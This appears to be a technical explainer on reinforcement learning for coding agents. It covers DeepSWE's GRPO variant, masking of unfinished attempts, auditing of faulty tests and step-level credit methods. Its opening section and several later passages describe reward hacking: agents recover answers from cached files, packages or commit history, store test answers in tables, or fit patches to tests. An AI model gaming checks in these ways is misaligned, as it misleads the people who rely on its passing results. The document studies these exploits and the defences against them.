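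### Whether a fixed reward can stay safe

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the policy becomes more capable. Its experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that tests alone became an unreliable reward for one model in one training setup. The monitor's list of patterns changed during training, and the paper does not compare it with a fixed list, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed monitor would have failed too.

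The Avalon team's compiler task tests this more directly. The environment's existing check for stored answers renamed the variables in the test programs, changed their spacing and ran them again. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it still matched all 518 altered programs. The team then made deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses and writing constants in another form, and the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. A table designed to ignore these changes might pass as well, which fits the Qwen Team's claim.

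A fixed rule can block some shortcuts if it removes what they depend on, instead of looking for signs of one particular trick. The complete solution that Zarov and colleagues propose is a rule of this kind, which is to generate new test programs for every build. An agent can't store the answers in a table because the programs don't exist yet when it writes the table. Similarly, removing a commit from the container prevents even a more skilled agent from reading it there.

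Xiaomi's two reports show why teams need to keep checking for reward hacking, even after checks on an earlier model found none. In January 2026, the MiMo-V2-Flash team wrote that it had cleaned its training containers and repeatedly confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking. By October, the report on MiMo-V2.6 described agents recovering solutions from cached files and preinstalled packages, and downloading a project's latest code. Both the models and the tasks had changed in between, so the agents' greater skill may not be the only cause of this behavior.

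The SWE-Master results suggest the opposite. Its reward rules and its block on the history stayed the same during reinforcement learning. In tests without the block, the model made 28 hacking attempts after reinforcement learning, down from 51 before. This shows that reinforcement learning on test results doesn't always increase reward hacking, though a single model of moderate ability can't refute a claim about increasingly capable ones.

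Fitting a patch to the tests is the hardest exploit to prevent. Fresh test cases help when a program can calculate the right answers, as it can for a compiler. For most repository issues, someone has to decide what the correct behaviour is, so a stronger policy may keep finding patches that pass the tests without solving the user's problem.

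## The reinforcement learning loop, with DeepSWE as the example

A test-based reward is a single number for a whole attempt, and the training loop uses it to update the model's weights. DeepSWE is a clear example because Together AI and the Agentica team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, without supervised training first.

### One training step

The team had about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym. Each training step went like this:

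1. The training program drew 64 tasks and started eight containers for each, or 512 in all.
2. In every container, the current policy worked on the problem until it called the finish tool or reached a limit on text length, number of steps or time (20 minutes).
3. A script ran a selection of the task's tests, with a limit of five minutes, and computed the test-based reward.
4. The program compared the eight rewards for each task and computed every attempt's advantage.
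5. It used the advantages to update the model's weights.

The official SWE-bench evaluation gives the tests 30 minutes. The five-minute limit speeds up training, but a correct patch earns 0 if the project's tests take longer.

All eight attempts at a task start from the same state. They turn out differently because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. An early difference, such as which file the model opens, affects everything that follows.

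A trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text the tools returned. The model reads all of it, but the update applies only to the tokens the model wrote. In the bookkeeping example, the model writes a command that runs `parse_amount("-0.50")`, and the container prints 50. Training on that 50 would teach the model to predict what programs print, when it should be learning which command to run.

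The run took 200 steps. That makes 102,400 attempts, with each task coming up about three times on average.

### The GRPO objective

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 for training models on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each action is. GRPO has no critic and measures each attempt against the average reward of its group. For one task, training tries to increase this quantity:

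```
J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t min( r_it × A_i , clip(r_it, 1-ε, 1+ε) × A_i )  -  β × KL

r_it = π_θ(token t of attempt i) / π_old(token t of attempt i)
A_i  = (R_i - mean(R)) / (std(R) + δ)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| G | The number of attempts at the task, 8 in DeepSWE |
| Σ_i, Σ_t | Sums over the attempts and over the tokens that the model wrote in each attempt |
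| L_i | The number of tokens that the model wrote in attempt i |
| π_θ, π_old | The probability of a token, given all the text before it, under the weights being updated and under the weights that produced the attempt |
| r_it | The ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1 before the first update |
| R_i, A_i | The reward and the advantage of attempt i |
| mean(R), std(R) | The average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards |
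| δ | A tiny number that prevents division by zero |
| clip, ε | Clip replaces a ratio below 1-ε with 1-ε and a ratio above 1+ε with 1+ε; ε is often 0.2 |
| KL, β | KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the starting model; β sets the strength of the penalty |

Suppose two of eight attempts at the bookkeeping bug pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing attempt has an advantage of (1 - 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one has (0 - 0.25) / 0.433 = -0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive edit or to a pointless search.

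The clip limits how much the policy can change from one batch of attempts. If a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it increases J only until it reaches 0.12. In a failing attempt, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.08. Taking the smaller of the two products preserves the incentive to correct a probability that an earlier update moved in the wrong direction. The clip has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1, but trainers often make several updates from the same attempts.

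### DeepSWE's changes to the formula

Together AI took several changes from earlier variants of GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and added two of its own. Song and colleagues adopted most of the same changes for SWE-Master and wrote out the resulting formula. With DeepSWE's rule for unfinished attempts added as the factor m_i, it becomes:

```
J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i m_i (1/L_max) Σ_t min( r_it × A_i , clip(r_it, 1-ε_low, 1+ε_high) × A_i )

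A_i  = R_i - (average reward of the other G-1 attempts)
```

The new advantage drops the division by the standard deviation and leaves each attempt out of the average against which it is measured. When two of eight attempts pass, a passing attempt now has an advantage of 1 - 1/7 = +0.86, and a failing one has 0 - 2/7 = -0.29. The table shows how the two versions treat other groups:

| Passes out of 8 | Standard GRPO: pass | Standard GRPO: fail | Leave-one-out: pass | Leave-one-out: fail |
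|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 | +1.00 | -0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 | +0.86 | -0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 | +0.57 | -0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 | +0.14 | -1.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, because their rewards vary least. When only one of eight attempts passes, that pass gets 2.65 times the weight of a pass in a group where half the attempts pass, compared with 1.75 times under DeepSWE's formula. This is risky in software tasks because a lone pass on a hard task may come from luck or a copied fix.

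The leave-one-out average matters much less. Together AI adopted it to reduce random variation in the updates, but for a fixed group size G, it only multiplies the plain difference from the mean by G/(G-1). With eight attempts, every advantage grows by a seventh, and their relative sizes stay the same.

DeepSWE also replaces the divisor L_i, an attempt's own length, with the constant L_max, the maximum context length, so that every token has the same weight. Under standard GRPO, a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens and one of 20,000 tokens carry the same total penalty, so each token in the longer attempt gets a tenth as much. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty by making failed attempts longer, and wrong answers tend to get longer during training.

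The higher upper clip limit counters a loss of variety in the model's attempts. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it falls too far, the model makes almost the same choices in all eight attempts, and the group no longer contains different rewards to compare. The usual limit of 1.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.50 rise to 0.60, but lets one at 0.01 rise only to 0.012. Unusual choices therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to success. Raising only the upper limit lets their probabilities increase faster.

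Some training recipes instead add a bonus for high entropy. Together AI found that the bonus made entropy grow exponentially until training collapsed, so it left the bonus out. It considers the bonus unnecessary if the starting model's entropy per token is between 0.3 and 1.

Removing the KL penalty allows the policy to move further from the starting model. The penalty protects the model's existing abilities, but it also limits changes that would increase the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) keeps the penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites a run with the penalty in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.6% to 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent can therefore learn with the penalty, although these examples do not show whether it would have learned more without it.

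The evidence for most of these changes is thin. Together AI compared its formula with standard GRPO on FrozenLake, a small grid game. The agent learned faster with the new formula, but the comparison tested several changes at once and included no software engineering tasks. The team tested only the rule for unfinished attempts separately, in runs with the smaller Qwen3-14B.

### Attempts that hit a limit

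An attempt can reach the limit on context, steps or time before the agent calls the finish tool. The files left in its container may still pass the tests, but Together AI doesn't reward such a pass. It sets m_i to 0 for all attempts that hit a limit, so they have no effect on the update. The team calls this compact filtering.

The reason is that some of these passes are accidental. Suppose an agent repairs `parse_amount` in its first ten steps but does not recognise that it has finished. It keeps editing unrelated files until it runs out of steps, and none of those edits happens to break a test. The reward is 1, so the update makes all of the agent's choices more likely, including dozens of aimless edits. In later attempts, the policy makes more such edits and stops less often. Some of these edits break working code, but the attempts that pass by luck still reinforce the habit. According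 to Together AI, training collapses once enough of this behaviour has built up.

With the mask, only attempts the agent chose to submit can earn a reward. According to Together AI, this encourages the agent to test its work until it can submit with confidence. In the comparison on Qwen3-14B, masking prevented or delayed the collapse.

However, masking also removes failures from training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) found that its agent's longest attempts were often loops of repeated actions. If these attempts are masked, the agent receives no penalty for looping and may do it more often.

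Their own reward penalises length instead. In the first stage of training, an attempt could take up to 40 turns, and from the tenth turn onwards it lost reward steadily, up to a full point at the limit. A pass after 25 turns earned 0.5, a pass at the limit earned 0, and a failure at the limit earned -1. Attempts that looped until the limit and failed therefore received the lowest reward, but slow, careful repairs also earned less than quick ones.

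Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's masking on SWE-Master and got the opposite of Together AI's result. The average reward kept falling, and training eventually collapsed. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the agent's attempts ran out of budget, and 24.3% of those had solved the issue. The agent typically kept writing and rewriting its own tests when it could have submitted.

SWE-Master solved this by automatically submitting the patch when an attempt ran out of budget, and giving it half the normal reward if it passed. Training then remained stable. Whether the half reward encourages or discourages such an attempt depends on the other three attempts in its group of four, because their mean reward is subtracted from its own. If one of the three submitted a correct patch, the unfinished attempt has an advantage of 0.5 - 1/3 = +0.17. If two did, its advantage is 0.5 - 2/3 = -0.17.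 The agent therefore still learns from unsubmitted repairs on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed, while on easier tasks it learns to submit in time.

Two teams that both report masking may also be running different algorithms, because a discarded attempt can still count in the group average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents instead of coding agents, keeps it in the average but not in the update. Take a group with two passes, four submitted failures and two attempts that ran out of time. If the unfinished attempts count as zeros, each submitted failure has an advantage of -0.29. If they are left out, the group shrinks to six and that advantage becomes -0.40.

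### Running 512 containers at once

Running the attempts takes a lot of infrastructure. Each DeepSWE step started 512 containers in parallel, and the team ran several experiments at once, which brought the total to thousands. Docker, the program that managed the containers, could not handle the requests and crashed.

The team moved to Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines. Each machine had about 200 processor cores and more than 6 TB of fast local disk. The team loaded the task images onto these disks in advance to avoid downloading an image for every attempt. The cluster could grow beyond 1,000 cores, adding machines when containers were waiting for space and removing those that had been underused for about 20 minutes.

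Song and colleagues had about 13,000 container images, too many for one machine, so they spread them over several and sent each attempt to the machine that held its image. Some attempts still failed because their containers didn't start. The training program would have counted these as bad repairs, so the team excluded them from both the rewards and the updates.

Slow attempts also delay training. Golubev and colleagues alternated strictly between generating attempts and updating the model. Their first stage generated 3,000 attempts per iteration, and the update could not start until the slowest had finished and the script had tested it. Many of the 128 GPUs could be idle during that wait. Updating the model while some attempts are still running would avoid the wait, but those attempts would then come from an older version of the model. The group accepted the delay to keep the experiment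 simple.

### DeepSWE's result

The run used 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, and averaged 43 minutes per step. Training on test results alone raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%, measured with one attempt per task. The model solved about 96 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks than it did before training.

Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's official description, reports an evaluation with a context of 64,000 tokens and at most 100 steps. The score is an average over 16 evaluation runs of the model from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

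Part of the gain may come from the model learning to submit its answers. In the validation curve that Together AI published for the run, an attempt counts as a success only if the agent submits its answer and passes all the tests. A model that often repaired the code but did not submit it would start with a low score and could improve without getting better at debugging.

The result was strong for an open model in July 2025, but not the best. Together AI's own table lists Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small at 46.6%, although with a different scaffold. DeepSWE ranked first among open models only with its 59% score, which required selecting among 16 attempts. It beat several models trained with stronger teacher models, including SWE-smith's at 40.2%, but those started from older and weaker Qwen models.

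Training with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off brought little improvement. Training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks also worked poorly, because the policy often failed all its attempts at them.

Later runs show that such experiments can be much smaller. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single machine with eight GPUs, using 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run. The model was smaller and the GPUs newer than DeepSWE's, so the difference in GPU-hours does not measure progress in the method.

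### Starting with supervised training

Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that it had first fine-tuned on trajectories from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, with and without the reasoning. These versions scored slightly below SWE-smith's 40.2%, so they started close to DeepSWE's final score. After 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, none had improved.

Two other teams found it useful to begin with supervised fine-tuning. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was failing to follow the scaffold's instructions. For instance, it would write two commands in one turn, or one that the scaffold couldn't read. The team ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 SWE-rebench tasks, and 6,548 attempts, about 9%, succeeded. They fine-tuned the model on these attempts, skipping the turns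 that caused formatting errors, and its score rose to 20.5% without help from a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning then raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 35.7%, and a second stage with twice the context and twice the turns raised it to 39.0%. On newer SWE-rebench tasks, however, the second stage made no clear difference. Scores went from 36.5% to 35.0% on tasks from May 2025 and from 31.2% to 31.7% on tasks from June 2025, both within the margin of error. The second stage's gain on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be specific to that benchmark's tasks.

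The ratio r_it assumes that π_old gives the true probability with which the model chose each token. A software update halfway through the project broke this assumption because the new version of the program that generated the attempts filtered out unlikely tokens by default. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten iterations. Performance recovered when the team switched the filters off.

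SWE-Master gained much more from its supervised stage than from reinforcement learning. In that stage, distillation from two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then added 3.6 points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way went from 27.6% to 33.4%.

### A run that did not learn

Papers seldom report failed runs, but *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes one from the author's own training logs. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with standard GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. Within about 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Its initial entropy was within the range that Together AI considers safe without an entropy bonus, so starting in that range does not guarantee a stable run.

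Verma made incremental repairs to the training over five more versions. In the second version, a KL penalty combined with a method that limits the updates that most reduce entropy kept training from collapsing. A later version added partial rewards for activity, such as running commands and producing a patch. The sixth remained stable for 146 steps, but its average reward stayed flat, at 0.196 near the start and 0.181 at the end. The agent had learned to perform the activity that earned partial rewards, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

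Verma says the main cause was that successes were rare, and adds the small number of tasks, the poorly chosen partial rewards and the model's size. Size alone can't explain the result, because SWE-Master's 4-billion-parameter model improved. Verma also suggests that denser rewards helped DeepSWE succeed, but DeepSWE's only reward was a 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt.

### What may explain the differences

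| Run | Starting model | Training before reinforcement learning | Attempts per step | Unfinished attempts | SWE-bench Verified, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (Together AI) | Qwen3-32B | None | 64 tasks × 8 | Masked | 23% → 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Own successes | 300 × 10, later 100 × 10 | Penalty for length | 20.5% → 39.0% |
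| SWE-Master (Song and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Distillation | 32 × 4 | Half reward for a pass | 57.8% → 61.4% |
| Verma | A 14-billion-parameter model | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | No improvement in training |

The starting success rate probably matters most. If the policy had a 23% chance of success on every task, about 12% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures, and the policy would learn nothing from them. At 5%, the share would be 66%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes both shares higher. Qwen3-32B had the higher success rate, so it could skip supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model used by Golubev and colleagues passed about 9% of its attempts, and many of its failures came from formatting errors, which a short round of fine-tuning could fix. Verma's model had neither a high starting success rate nor fine-tuning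 beforehand.

The same reasoning doesn't explain why Together AI's fine-tuned models stopped improving at around 40%, while SWE-Master improved from a much higher score. Song and colleagues trained SWE-Master on a more varied mixture of tasks, which may have left it more to learn through reinforcement learning. Together AI's models, which had imitated Claude, may also have become too uniform in their choices or copied a working style that did not fit the training limits. Together AI does not report which of these happened.

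Tight limits could matter especially when combined with masking. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the guide to the training code, uses a training context of 16,000 tokens, a quarter of the length used in evaluation. Successful trajectories in SWE-Gym averaged about 19,000 tokens, although they came from other models and a different scaffold. A model that had learned to produce trajectories of that length would often hit the 16,000-token limit, and masking would then discard much of its work, both good and bad.

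The results on masking may conflict because the agents ran out of budget for different reasons. In Together AI's account, the agents wandered after succeeding by accident, so discarding their attempts kept bad examples out of training. SWE-Master's agents had learned long, cautious working habits from their teachers and often kept checking a patch that was already correct. Discarding those attempts threw away useful examples and left the excessive checking unpenalized. SkyRL-Agent, another project that *Arctic-SWE* cites, trained successfully with masking, but it also gave its agents hints to help them recover from mistakes. None of these teams compared masking, half rewards and a length penalty on the same starting model and tasks, so the choice among them still depends on why a particular agent fails to finish.

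## Getting more signal from one pass-or-fail reward

A pass-or-fail reward from tests provides little information for training. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, comparing them produces no update. If the rewards differ, every step in an attempt still gets the same credit, even if one was a good search and another a bad edit. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty makes identical rewards less common, but telling good steps from bad ones takes more information than the final result provides.

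### Groups that produce no update

When all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every attempt's advantage is zero. If the policy solves the task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability *p*^8 + (1-*p*)^8. The table also gives the figures for groups of 16.

| Chance of solving the task in one attempt | Uniform groups with 8 attempts | Uniform groups with 16 attempts |
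|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

Larger groups help less than the table suggests, because they use more attempts. If a team runs 16 attempts on tasks that the policy solves 5% of the time, two groups of eight give an average of 0.67 useful groups, and one group of 16 gives 0.56.

Uniform groups are common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a study by researchers at the chip company AMD and several universities, examined 3,840 groups of eight attempts recorded while training a model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. Only 61.6% of the groups contained both passes and failures. Every attempt failed in 20.7% of the groups, and every attempt passed in 17.7%, even though the team had left out tasks that the starting model solved in all eight trial attempts.

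Together AI also chose DeepSWE's tasks by difficulty. The policy often failed every attempt at SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks. Together AI says R2E-Gym worked best because its tasks covered a gradual range of difficulty, so the agent could solve harder ones as it improved, but it gives no figures for this comparison. The result also depends on the model. Many SWE-Gym tasks were too easy for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the model used in the SWE-Gym study, which solved 379 of 1,087 audited tasks in all eight trial attempts.

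A team can try every task several times with the starting model and drop those it never or always solves. But solve rates change during training, so the selection goes out of date. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead filters tasks by the current policy's results. The program makes 16 attempts at a task and discards the group if all of them pass or all fail. The task then returns to the pool. Hard tasks get more retries than easy ones because a later version of the policy may solve them. The program keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full.

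Every group in the batch then produces an update, but the discarded attempts still use computing time. The retries also raise the share of hard tasks as training goes on, and the agents' attempts became longer under every reward the team tried.

Supervised training, by contrast, gives easy tasks too much weight, because every repeated success adds another example. Pan and colleagues therefore capped successes at two per task in SWE-Gym experiments, similar to SWE-smith's cap of three.

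### What a solve rate misses

A task's solve rate shows whether it will produce an update, but not whether that update will improve the model. The Qwen Team had already found that defective tasks were more common among those a model never solved. The SWE-Gym study examined the tests one check at a time and measured how faulty tests affected training.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared every check in the Fail-to-Pass tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check as likely to reject a valid repair, agents based on both models wrote repairs that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the flagged detail. A task counted as faulty only if such a repair failed its tests and at least one of the models judged the repair reasonable.

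The models judged 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) to be faulty, though some of these verdicts are probably too harsh. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspicious checks without seeing the verdicts, and they agreed that for 33 of them, neither the issue nor the repository settled what the check required.

The team repaired 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the problem statement. In one case, one added sentence raised the starting model's result from no passes to seven out of eight. The team removed the faulty tasks it couldn't repair. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use.

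The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 15% of which the starting model had never solved. For the filtered set, they replaced those tasks with ones the model sometimes solved. The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, with the same mix of difficulty as the original set.

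| Training set | Groups that produced an update | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 61.6% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Filtered by solve rate | 70.8% | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 65.9% | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited tasks gave the best scores, although the filtered set produced more updates. This may be because the filter kept the faulty tasks that produced updates. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks were faulty, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks removed mostly faulty ones, but those faulty tasks almost never produced an update, so removing them mostly saved computing time. The filter kept all 85 faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied 19.5% of all the groups that produced an update.

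One of these tasks, from pandas, is to add a warning when users pass JSON data directly as text. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developer's sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently, so the update rewarded matching the developer's wording.

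The evidence that auditing helps is moderately strong. Every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than every run on original tasks, although the scores of individual runs overlap on each benchmark. Runs on the filtered set gained less on average than runs on the original set, but only because of one poor run, so this result is less certain.

The experiment also can't show why the audited tasks worked better. The audited set had fewer faulty tests, but it also had hard tasks that the model could eventually solve. Tasks that the starting model had never solved supplied 6.9% of the useful groups in the audited set and 2.6% in the original.

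The tests also accepted wrong patches, which made up at least 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks. The team added tests that caught about a quarter of these, but training with the stricter tests did not detectably change the benchmark scores. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores may not reflect an improvement from the stricter training tests.

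Faulty tests may explain part of DeepSWE's difficulty with SWE-Gym. In the pool that the team drew the original set from, Qwen3.5-9B never solved 54% of the tasks, and 71% of those were faulty. This explanation fits SWE-smith less well, because the agent can read and run SWE-smith's tests.

### Credit for milestones

Even with sound tests, the final result doesn't show which steps of a long attempt helped. Cui and colleagues therefore measure the agent's progress during the attempt and give each step credit for the change it makes:

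1. The program starts two identical sandboxes, or isolated working copies. The agent works in one of them, and the other serves as a shadow copy.
2. The program records how much the agent has seen of the relevant files, which are usually those edited by the gold patch. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in a search result and as 1 once the agent has seen its contents.
3. Whenever the agent changes the repository, the shadow copy repeats the change and runs the tests while the agent carries on working.
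4. The program combines the files seen and the test results into a progress score. A step's own credit is the rise or fall in this score.
5. Each step also receives a small share of the credit that later steps earn, since a successful edit often depends on an earlier search.

In symbols:

```
V_t   = F_t - 0.1 × (1 if B_t > 0, otherwise 0) - 0.5 × B_t
Φ_t   = 0.05 × N_t + 0.2 × V_t
r_t   = Φ_t - Φ_(t-1)
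C_t   = r_t + 0.2 × Σ_(u>t) 0.9^(u-t) × r_u
A_t   = A_outcome + C_t
```

N is the average score of the relevant files, F is the share of Fail-to-Pass tests that now pass, and B is the share of Pass-to-Pass tests that the agent has broken. Φ is the progress score, and A_outcome is the leave-one-out advantage that DeepSWE also uses. A step loses another 0.25 if it contains a badly formatted tool call.

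Suppose an agent fixes the bookkeeping bug in the seven steps listed below. The task has one relevant file, one Fail-to-Pass test and, in this example, three Pass-to-Pass tests. The first edit fixes "-0.50" but breaks the test with the leading space, so V rises from 0 to 1 - 0.1 - 0.5/3 = 0.73.

| Step | Change in progress score | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the function | +0.010 | +0.045 |
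| Open the file | +0.040 | +0.071 |
| Reproduce the bug | 0 | +0.034 |
| Change the sign check | +0.147 | +0.155 |
| Run the existing tests | 0 | +0.010 |
| Strip the spaces | +0.053 | +0.053 |
| Submit | 0 | 0 |

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. The advantage from the final result is +0.80 for a passing attempt, so the first edit gets a total of +0.96 and the test run gets +0.81. In an attempt that stops after the first edit, the edit gets -0.12 and the decision to submit gets -0.27. The final result still has the largest effect, but the mistaken decision to submit gets a larger penalty than the edit.

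The example also shows that this method can give too little reward to a useful step. Running the existing tests revealed the broken case and made the final repair possible, but that step earned very little reward because it changed neither the code nor the list of files seen.

Rewarding changes in a score also prevents some reward hacking. An agent earns nothing extra for reading a file twice, and if it breaks a test so that it can repair it, it loses as much reward for the damage as it gains for the repair.

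The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench V2. The methods it compared included SWE-TRACE, in which another language model grades each attempt against criteria written for that task.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
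| SWE-MILE without milestone credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the milestone credit. Adding this credit raised the score by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent needed fewer turns. Credit for progress on tests mattered more than credit for finding files. The SWE-bench Verified score fell to 60.7% without the test credit and to 62.0% without the file credit.

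Cui and colleagues give the score of the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each method and don't report how much results varied between training runs. In the SWE-Gym study, which trained the same starting model, the standard deviation between runs was one to two points on SWE-bench Verified. A gain of 4.4 points is therefore probably more than chance, but its size is uncertain.

The method assumes that the shadow copy can reproduce the agent's changes exactly and that partial test results reflect real progress. Many tasks have few tests to supply partial results. The median number of Fail-to-Pass tests was two in the SWE-Gym study's original set and one in its audited set. A faulty test would give misleading credit during the attempt as well as at the end. The file score has a similar bias, because an agent that makes a valid repair in a different file from the developer's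 earns no credit for finding that file.

The extra overhead is small for bug repair. The shadow copy ran the tests about four times per attempt, and each run took roughly nine seconds, including the replay. Most of this testing happened while the agent was working, so it delayed an average attempt by 2.1 seconds. It also used processors on the training machines that would otherwise have been partly idle.

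The overhead is much higher when the agent has to write a whole repository. Even after combining some of the runs, the program ran the tests about 27 times per attempt, and each run took more than five minutes. It needed four shadow copies per attempt, and they finished by the time the agent did in only 35% of attempts. Milestone credit still raised the score on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of task, to 33.1%, compared with 28.0% for GRPO.

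### Replaying an attempt with a different action

Another way to judge a step is to find out what happens without it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, return to a point in the middle of an attempt, have the agent do something else, and compare the final test results:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. In each attempt, the program selects up to four steps at which the policy was uncertain about what to do, with a preference for edits and shell commands over reading files.
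3. For each selected step, it restores the repository and the conversation to their state just before the action.
4. The policy chooses a different action and continues from there until it submits or runs out of turns.
5. The tests score this alternative branch. The original step's advantage is the original attempt's reward minus the branch's reward, which gives +1, 0 or -1.
6. All other steps keep the usual group-based advantage. The update uses only the original attempt, and the program doesn't train on the branch.

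In the bookkeeping attempt, the program might return to the moment before the agent ran the existing tests. If the policy submits immediately, the leading-space test fails and the branch gets a reward of 0, so running the tests receives an advantage of +1. Milestone credit gave that step almost nothing. If the branch also passes, perhaps because the agent notices the problem in another way, the step receives an advantage of 0.

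The formula can also produce a signal when all the original attempts in a group get the same reward. If all eight fail but one branch passes, the step that the branch replaced receives -1. The policy then learns to avoid the original action, although it doesn't train on the successful one.

A single comparison is very noisy because the policy also makes random choices after the selected step. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of success whichever action it takes at that step. The original and the branch will still end differently half the time, and the step will get +1 or -1 even though the action didn't affect the chance of success. These errors average out over many attempts, but each one adds noise to the update.

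The comparison also depends on the quality of the tests. In one of the paper's examples, an agent made a typo in an error message and failed a test that checked the wording. A branch with the expected message passed, so the original edit received -1. That seems fair for a typo, but if the issue didn't specify the message, a sensible alternative wording would receive the same penalty.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. Because the branches take extra time, they also continued the ordinary GRPO run until it had used as much computing time as the new method.

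| Method | Computing time (H100 GPU-hours) | Original attempts | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 188 | 24,000 | 36.4% |
| GRPO, extended | 321 | 37,824 | 36.7% |
| SWE-TRACE | 233 | 24,000 | 39.1% |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 321 | 24,000 | 41.7% |

The longer GRPO run improved by only 0.3 points, so more computing alone doesn't explain the gain. Another experiment tested whether the branches helped only by finding more successful attempts. With 48 GPU-hours per run, the team replaced an original attempt with a branch whenever the branch did better, then applied ordinary GRPO. This reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO without branches and 36.2% for the full method. Using the branches to judge individual steps was therefore more useful than substituting them for weaker attempts.

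The method requires up to 96,000 extra branches for 24,000 original attempts, although each branch starts partway through an attempt and is much shorter than a full one. Restoring the sandboxes and running the branches took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours. In the 48-hour experiments, the advantage over GRPO fell from 2.8 points to 1.4 when the team doubled the GPU time needed for restoring and replaying, and disappeared when they quadrupled it. A project with large containers or slow tests might therefore do better with ordinary GRPO.

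The method also needs sandboxes that return to exactly the same state. The researchers ran each gold patch three times with the tests in different orders and discarded tasks with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8% of the SWE-Gym candidates and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench. They also fixed the versions of downloadable packages and recorded responses from websites. When they disturbed 10% of the replayed steps, the score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above GRPO's.

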